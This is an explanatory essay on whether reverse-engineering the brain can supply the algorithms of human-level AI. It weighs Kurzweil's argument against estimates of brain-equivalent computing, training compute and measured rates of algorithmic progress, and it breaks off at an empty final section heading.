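# Will reverse-engineering the brain yield the algorithms of human intelligence? Hardware, software and AI timelines

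## The argument and the terms it uses

Reverse-engineering the brain means studying it to learn how it produces intelligence, in enough detail to build something that does the same. Some people who forecast human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, expect its algorithms to come from this research. They hold that computers are already powerful enough, or soon will be, and that engineers lack only the right algorithms. They reason that the brain must already run algorithms that work, since it is intelligent, and that studying it should reveal them. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

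If computing power is what limits human-level AI, forecasters can estimate its date from trends in chips and spending, but if algorithms are the limit, the date depends on a discovery that might come next year or in fifty years. Forecasters use the argument about the brain to try to date that discovery too, by extending trends in brain scanning and brain modelling to the point where they expect the algorithms to be found.

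### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains roughly a hundred billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and a human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion of them. At most synapses, the sending cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the receiving cell more or less likely to respond.

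The receiving neuron adds up its inputs. When the total passes a threshold, a brief pulse of voltage, called a spike, travels down the axon to the next set of synapses. Kurzweil retells how the neuroscientist E. D. Adrian came across spikes in 1928. Adrian had connected electrodes on a toad's optic nerve to a loudspeaker and could not explain the noises that filled the nearly dark room. The noises matched Adrian's own movements, which the toad could see. The experiment led to the lasting finding that sensory nerves fire more often when the stimulus is stronger.

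Synapses also change with use. Neuroscientists use the term plasticity for lasting changes in the strength or number of synapses, and they regard these changes as the basis of learning. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Hebb's rule is an example of a learning algorithm, the rule by which a brain or a program changes with experience. A learning algorithm is separate from what is learned with it, so two children with the same algorithm can grow up speaking different languages, such as French and Korean.

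An algorithm is a procedure of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as long division. It does not depend on a particular machine, since a computer and a pupil with a pencil can both carry it out. In this debate, hardware means the physical computing capacity available: how many operations a machine performs per second, how much it can hold in memory and how fast it can move data. Software means the algorithms that would turn this capacity into intelligence, including the learning rules and the goals that guide training.

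The debate uses "software" more narrowly than everyday usage, which would also count a program's accumulated knowledge. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years teaching a research computer to recognise continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Once the training had succeeded, anyone could copy the finished patterns to another computer in seconds. The forecasters think the missing software is a method of learning and reasoning that would work as well across the whole range of human abilities as the company's method did for speech.

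### Kurzweil's argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil spreads the case over several chapters. It comes down to six premises:

1. Thinking is computation. Neurons process information, and a machine made of other materials could do the same processing.
2. Hardware that matches the brain exists or soon will. In 2005 Kurzweil judged that the largest supercomputers had already reached the low end of his estimates for the brain.
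3. So the missing part is software.
4. The brain is a working example of that software, and its design is simple enough for people to learn. Each region repeats the same patterns of wiring many times over, so nobody has to decipher every connection separately.
5. Scanning and simulation will expose the brain's principles of operation.
6. Engineers can then implement those principles in machines, refine them, and run them on circuits far faster than neurons.

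Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI and describes understanding the software as "even more critical". He had made much the same point in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. His definition of human-level AI is also more demanding than the usual one, because it includes musical and artistic aptitude, physical movement through the world and appropriate responses to emotion, as well as intellectual work.

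The argument depends heavily on the claim about scanning, which Kurzweil supports with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers had to work out how an unfamiliar computer operates using only magnetic sensors placed around the outside. They would notice that a certain circuit board and the hard disk become active whenever the machine updates a database, and might guess that the disk has to do with long-term memory. They would learn where and when things happen but almost nothing about how. Kurzweil concedes that most brain-scanning research of his day was in this position. But if the engineers could attach fast, precise sensors to chosen points in the circuit, they could follow the signals as the machine transforms them, as electrical engineers do when they reverse-engineer a competitor's product. Kurzweil thought neuroscience was about to get such sensors, because the resolution of brain scanning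 was doubling roughly every year.

The first three premises support the conclusion that algorithms are what is missing, and the last three that the brain will provide them. A reader can accept the first conclusion without the second, and expect the algorithms to come from computer scientists who never look at a neuron. Kurzweil leaves room for this in the essay on Edge, where he says that reverse-engineering the brain is not the only route to human-level AI, though he calls it a critical source of knowledge. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast without measuring its pace in years or comparing it with the pace of hardware. Understanding of the brain could therefore grow exponentially, as he says, and still be insufficient until decades after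 computers are powerful enough.

Some researchers, such as the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, reject the first premise and hold that no digital computer could reproduce what a brain does. Kurzweil answers objections of this kind by arguing that digital machines can model the brain's continuous processes to any degree of accuracy, and that if brains turned out to use quantum effects, engineers could build machines that use them too.

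### Allen and Greaves's three routes

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published a reply in *MIT Technology Review*. They agreed with Kurzweil that human-level AI needs new software, writing that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). They disagreed with him about where the software would come from. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three possibilities in their argument: people gain a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

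They argued that understanding the brain would be slow because neuroscience had only begun to explain human cognition, advances irregularly through unpredictable discoveries, and is slowed further by what they called a "complexity brake." They argued that duplicating the brain would take more than a good scan, which leaves out how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. A programmer with a complete diagram of its anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how everything functions together. They also thought AI research in 2011 was a long way from building intelligence from scratch and showed no sign of exponential improvement.

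Allen and Greaves carry the heavier burden of proof, because their argument requires all three routes to be slow, and one quick route would be enough to produce human-level AI. AI Impacts adds that they gave only qualitative support for their claims about pace, and that "progress is slow and there is far to go" does not by itself rule out arrival by a particular year. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil. The two sides had no agreed measure of progress in neuroscience, so Kurzweil could see exponential growth in the same decade of research where Allen and Greaves saw a field just starting out.

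Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had mischaracterised the plan. He said he had never proposed simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wanted researchers to learn how individual types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and to use the results to find "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". This aim is more modest than finding the software of intelligence in the brain, and easier to defend, because AI could benefit from such methods even if most of its algorithms came from elsewhere.

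### Copying, extracting and borrowing

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reverse-engineering", which people use for at least three projects. The most literal is to copy a brain without understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended this possibility against Allen, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. If so, a detailed enough scan running on a powerful enough computer would think even if nobody could explain why.

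Kurzweil accepts that copying a brain from a scan could work in theory but doubts that it would in practice, because somebody has to decide what the scan must record. At a synapse, for example, the crucial detail might be the overall level of neurotransmitters, the position of the molecules or their shape, and a scan that recorded the wrong one would produce a copy that did not work. Kurzweil thinks researchers could not confirm which details are crucial without first confirming a theory of how the brain operates. He also estimates that capturing the details of a particular person's brain takes about a thousand times as much computation as reproducing what its regions do.

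The project Kurzweil has in mind is to extract the brain's principles. His favourite example is the work of Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist who modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound. Watts used research on specific types of neurons and their connections to work out how each stage transforms the signal, then wrote software that performs the same transformations in real time and could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil reports that a speech recogniser fed by Watts's models could pick out one speaker against background noise, which automated systems had not managed before. This fully counts as extraction because the principles came from measurements of the brain and proved useful in a machine. Watts's success makes the approach credible for hearing, but it is weaker evidence for language or planning because hearing is a single, well-studied sensory system.

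The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* distinguishes extracting the brain's principles from explaining everything it does. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with human-like breadth.) The essay's author thinks scientists are unlikely, in the foreseeable future, to explain everything that even the simplest worm's nervous system does, down to the physical details, but denies that this makes brain-inspired AI hard. If that is right, a builder could succeed with much less than the detailed scientific understanding that Allen and Greaves asked for.

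The loosest project is to borrow an idea from the brain and develop it with little further regard for biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Many of the artificial neural networks behind today's most powerful AI, including ChatGPT, build on their framework. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the original framework "complete rubbish" as a description of the brain. Kurzweil judged it "essentially valid", though he thought real neurons far more complex. He also observed that backpropagation, a standard method for training artificial networks, is not a feasible account of how brains learn, because it needs backward connections that mammalian brains do not appear to have.

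How much reverse-engineering the brain has contributed to modern AI therefore depends on what the term includes. Someone who includes loose borrowing from the brain can count ChatGPT as a success for the brain-based approach, while someone who requires principles that researchers extracted from measurements will see it as mostly engineering and place it under Allen and Greaves's option of building intelligence from scratch.

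### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is physically implemented. These levels help specify what an explanation of the brain would have to cover.

A pocket calculator that displays 42 when someone types 27 + 15 can be explained at three levels. At the level of what it computes, the calculator adds two numbers, and the rules of arithmetic determine their sum. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It might work digit by digit in decimal, adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1. It might instead convert both numbers to binary, add 11011 to 1111 and convert the result back, or look up the answer in a very large stored table. The physical level describes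 the transistors and the battery. A machine with brass gears could run the same decimal procedure without either.

Knowledge at one level does not automatically give knowledge at another. Someone who sees only the calculator's keys and display cannot tell whether it works in decimal or binary, and someone with a perfect map of its transistors may still not know that it adds. Reverse-engineering the brain for AI is mainly a search for the algorithm, but scanners and microscopes collect mostly physical data.

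Kurzweil's optimism rests on a similar distinction. He notes that the equations for one transistor are complicated, yet a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. A speech-recognition program may take only a few pages of equations, with no semiconductor physics in them. He expects a whole brain region to be similarly simpler to describe than the neurons in it. But engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the physics, while nothing required evolution to keep the brain's computation separate from its physics. The biologist Thomas Ray, a critic whom Kurzweil quotes, gives the neuron's membrane as an example, because it both holds the cell together and carries signals. If much of the brain is like that, researchers may struggle to tell which physical details belong to the algorithm and which only keep the cell alive.

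### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, using definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of detail.

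Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different inner workings are compatible with the same text.

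The words "at a chosen level of detail" leave open whether an emulation would behave like the original brain. A model that reproduced a brain's spikes and synapses but omitted the chemistry inside each cell would count as an emulation at the level of neurons, even if it behaved differently from the original. Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation faithful if it behaves like the original, and they say that nobody yet knows which biological details this requires. Candidates include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the rules by which synapses change.

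A program that did nearly all the intellectual work people do would count as human-level AI even if its inner workings were nothing like a brain's. A faithful emulation of a capable person's brain would presumably count too, but its builders might not know what algorithm it was running, and so might have little idea how to simplify or improve it.

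## How much computing power a brain-equivalent program needs

Kurzweil's second premise, that hardware to match the brain exists or soon will, depends on how much computing the brain does. Researchers usually estimate this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which counts arithmetic operations on real numbers. Published estimates differ so much that they are easiest to compare as powers of ten. The number 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and 10¹⁶ is ten times as large.

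*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Neurons do not perform FLOPs, so nobody can count them directly. Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, a program that matches the brain might need fewer FLOP/s than the estimate.

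### Scaling up from part of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which engineers could already imitate. The retina detects edges and movement, then sends signals to the brain along the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each of the nerve's million fibres reports one edge or movement about ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

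The result depends on what one scales by. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that scaled up the same billion operations by the number of neurons and came to 10¹³. The figure for the retina may also be too low. It works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve, while some artificial networks that predict the firing of a single neuron use between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats those networks as weak evidence, and also gives little weight to Moravec's method because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina.

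Kurzweil scaled up from Lloyd Watts's models of hearing to estimate 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave him 10¹⁵. He settled on a higher figure, 10¹⁶, for reproducing what all the brain's regions do. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes his separate calculation for a copy that includes the individual neurons. He estimated that the brain's synapses handle 10¹⁶ signals per second and that each signal takes about 1,000 calculations to reproduce, which makes 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

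Kurzweil's calculation assumes that synapses work at full speed. He took 10¹⁴ connections and assumed that each one resets in five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. Neurons fire far less often than that on average, and Carlsmith used a much lower rate in his own estimate.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second and by the number of FLOPs needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

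Most sources put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use too much energy for the average to be that high. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike arriving at a synapse. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition. The higher figure allows for complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds.

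The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1, or 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100, or 10¹⁷. An intermediate combination of 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOPs per spike gives 10¹⁵, which is also Carlsmith's best guess. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹.

A program must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple model needs roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a hundred billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Neuroscientists don't know which level of detail is necessary. They don't know what task most circuits perform, so they can't test whether those circuits would still work with simplified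 neurons.

Carlsmith checks his range against two other methods. The first uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10²² bits per second, and a single FLOP on an ordinary computer takes many bit erasures. The second is AI Impacts' comparison of how fast brains and supercomputers move information, which suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

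Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports figures from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says they vary because there is no standard answer to how much computation a brain does. But Kurzweil's premise can hold without a precise figure. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. If Carlsmith is roughly right, the largest computers have had enough raw computing power for years.

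### Copying neurons or running their algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks much less computing power would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he distinguishes between simulating neurons that run an algorithm and running the same algorithm directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator do the multiplication. The answer would be the same, but the laptop would take orders of magnitude longer because it would have to keep track of thousands of interacting parts.

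Byrnes's other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could play its games using emulators that took shortcuts and needed patches for some games. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Another program simulated every transistor in still older games, and it could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at normal speed on even the fastest computers of 2011.

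A program could do the job of some circuits in the nervous system with less computation than it would take to simulate their neurons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes describes a circuit in which about thirty neurons pass activity round in a loop to produce a steady rhythm. A programmer could simulate all thirty neurons and their connections, or calculate the rhythm directly with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). Byrnes also suspects that the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals. If so, a program on fast chips might not need most of it.

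Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method. He prefers the lower figure for the number of synapses and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He guesses that running the algorithm directly would reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100, so he calls 10¹⁴ "a very conservative upper bound". An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, about three years after researchers learn how to build an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, one PC with this card could run it at human speed. The median forecast on the website Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for an AI that Byrnes considers much less capable.

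The calculator and console examples are good evidence that simulating a machine's parts takes more computing than running its algorithm. They don't show how much less computing a brain's algorithm would need, and Byrnes says he offers the factor of 100 without justification. The people who wrote the fast console emulators knew what the console's chips were for, so they could tell which details to leave out. Nobody has that knowledge for most of the brain. Byrnes mainly worries that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with much more computing.

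An emulation can't use most of these savings, because it has to reproduce the causal processes inside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a detailed emulation that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Running a human brain this way in real time would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 140,000 times Byrnes's figure.

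Most of the difference comes from how often the program does its calculations. Carlsmith and Byrnes count operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less. A detailed emulation may update every synapse at every time step, which means 10,000 updates a second if each step is a tenth of a millisecond. With 10¹⁴ synapses and about ten operations per update, the synapses alone require 10¹⁹ operations a second.

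The computing power needed could rise much further if finer details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural networks to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. At a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the requirement to fall between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The lower end of that range is within reach of today's largest computing clusters, but the upper end is far beyond them, so Kurzweil's hardware premise is much less secure for copying a brain than for running its algorithm.

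### Memory and the movement of data

Computers also need to store and move information. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. A program can skip the arithmetic for synapses that have not received a spike, but it still has to keep the strength of every synapse in memory because the next spike could arrive at any of them.

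*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's storage at about 10¹⁵ bytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much would take about 12,500 of them. About fifteen H100s could supply Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Storing the synapse strengths for a very large brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had available, so his program generated the simulated brain's wiring again at every time step.

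Fetching data from memory is a further problem. A graphics chip of around 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but read only about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. This suits programs that use each number many times after fetching it, but a brain simulation may use a synapse's stored strength for just one addition when a spike arrives. If each synapse took up one byte, the chip could handle about 10¹² spikes a second, a hundredth of what Byrnes's estimate requires, and nearly all its arithmetic capacity would go unused. In a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a commenter accepted 10¹⁴ spikes a second as the better estimate but objected that graphics chips handle such scattered operations very differently from brains. In a brain, the synapse that stores the strength of a connection also applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched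 from elsewhere.

Byrnes answers that a program would not need a separate number for every synapse. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model also holds, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, which implies around 10 gigabytes for the entire cortex. The RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second.

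Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but he kept his original probabilities. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of Byrnes's post, expected that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic. He also argued that compressing the brain's memories would increase the amount of calculation needed to use them. Counting FLOP/s cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how the brain stores what it has learned.

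Operation counts can mislead for commercial AI too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the total arithmetic the chips could do, which rose 2.6-fold.

### Training and the lifetime anchor

A program that can run on one graphics card might still need a huge computer for its training. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. The estimates for the brain so far cover only running a mind that has already learned what an adult knows.

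The same figures can also give an estimate of the computation needed for training, since people learn with the same brain. Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra based the "lifetime anchor" on this number in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. The anchor is one of several starting points the report uses to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

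According to Byrnes, Cotra multiplied the figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected engineers' methods to be less efficient than the brain's. This put the middle of her estimate at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but she still gave the approach a weight of only 5%. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used 10²³ to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra reasoned that if transformative AI were that cheap, some well-funded company could have built it already. She also noted that many AI systems needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

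Training runs have since gone far beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That equals 500 human lifetimes of brain computation at Carlsmith's best guess, or five at the top of his range. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than Cotra's adjusted figure.

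Someone who accepts Kurzweil's argument would take this as evidence that the brain has a better learning algorithm, since a person learns with a small fraction of the computing and data. Not having that algorithm would also explain why companies that could afford 10²⁴ FLOP did not get transformative AI from it. As Byrnes puts it, "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." But his reply to Cotra starts from the assumption that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, one that people could understand but haven't yet discovered. He says he doesn't fully believe this and is assuming it for the sake of argument.

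The gap may also exist because the brain does more computing than Carlsmith estimates. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs. Children may also inherit much of what they need from evolution, in which case 10²⁴ FLOP covers only the last part of the learning.

Brains and AI systems also divide their computing differently between learning and work. Byrnes calculates that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Some people explain the difference by saying that a brain of our size might learn best from millions of years of experience, but nobody lives that long. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it accounts for most of the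 gap.

### The cost of finding the algorithm

None of these totals includes the work of discovering the algorithm. Researchers have to try many designs, and they usually have to train each one, at least on a small scale, to find out whether it works. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, for example, OpenAI used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably more on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. The company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is 900 times what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost in 2019.

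A gaming PC might therefore be powerful enough to run a human-level AI, and $10 million might be enough to train one, even though nobody knows how to write the program. Kurzweil describes this situation, in which the hardware is ready and only the software is missing. But finding an ideal algorithm may take more computing power than running it. If researchers discover algorithms mainly by training and comparing many candidates, a shortage of computing power could still be delaying the software.

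## Whether better algorithms can stand in for more computing power

Kurzweil argues that once hardware is sufficient, the remaining obstacle is software. That holds only if a shortage of computing power does not also limit the search for algorithms. Whether it does depends on how far researchers' ideas can make up for a lack of chips.

### What a bottleneck is

The bottleneck in a process is the input whose increase would speed progress most. It can be identified by increasing each input by the same proportion, with the others held fixed, and comparing the results. Which input is the bottleneck depends on whether the inputs can replace each other.

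Suppose a laboratory improves AI with researchers, who think of ideas, and chips, which test them. We count the present amount of each, and the present speed of progress, as 1. If researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, careful thought about an idea works as well as a test, and the speed of progress is the average of the two inputs. If they are perfect complements, progress requires both ideas and tests of them, so the speed equals the smaller input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula between these two extremes, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table gives the new speed of progress after each change.

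| How researchers and chips combine | Twice the chips | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Tadepalli's formula | 1.37 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Tadepalli's formula, researchers are the bottleneck by a small margin. If researchers and chips are perfect complements, adding only researchers or only chips doesn't help, because this laboratory has exactly as many chips as its researchers can use. If it had started with twice as many chips, doubling the researchers would have doubled its speed, and more chips would have added nothing. Kurzweil's argument assumes a situation like that, in which hardware sits idle because researchers lack ideas. But if researchers have ideas waiting to be tested, hardware is the bottleneck, even if the program they are looking for would run on a gaming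 PC.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for perfect complements, 1 for formulas like Tadepalli's, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

A better algorithm reduces the computing a company needs to train a model to a given standard, so the two are substitutes to some degree. But finding better algorithms may require computing for experiments that researchers cannot replace with thought, which would make computing and thought complements in research.

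### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. A new method that matches an old one with half the computing power has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains for the years 2012 to 2023. They gathered results for 231 language models on standard collections of text, where the score reflects how well a model predicts the next word. Then they fitted a version of a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

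loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. The loss falls as N or D increases. To account for better algorithms, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, as if a newer model had more parameters and training text than it did. They estimated the speed of algorithmic progress from the growth rates that best fitted the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so they could convert the result into computing power.

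Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Moore's law, the trend in chips, corresponds to a doubling about every two years. On the central estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, while the computing power developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling up and 5–40% to algorithms.

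Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, because early researchers trained their models with far too little computing power to make the comparison. Developers also adopted better algorithms and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, revisited the question in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for training as a whole is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over five years, twofold annual progress would make algorithms 32 times as efficient and fiftyfold progress would make them about 300 million times as efficient, so a forecaster who relies on such a trend can get almost any date from it.

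### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

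They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, in line with the trend for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to Transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding about how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text, multiplied the gain by another 3.7. The overall gain at that scale was 3,360-fold, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

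This means the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company builds the same improved kind of Transformer every year, using more computing power each time. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would record rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

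So better algorithms and larger computers are partly complements even in training. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP per model may have gained only a factor of 20 from a decade of new algorithms, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law over the same period. The figures for large models are less certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their conclusions about the largest models extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning LSTMs more thoroughly might narrow the gap.

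Still, one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain they measured, and they describe progress as long periods of small refinements with rare jumps. That pattern favours Kurzweil's side, because the brain might contain an idea as valuable as the Transformer. But researchers might not recognise it in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. An idea can also look poor at small scale and work well at large scale, so someone who extracted a learning rule from the brain could need a very large computer to find out whether it worked.

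### Better data and usable chips

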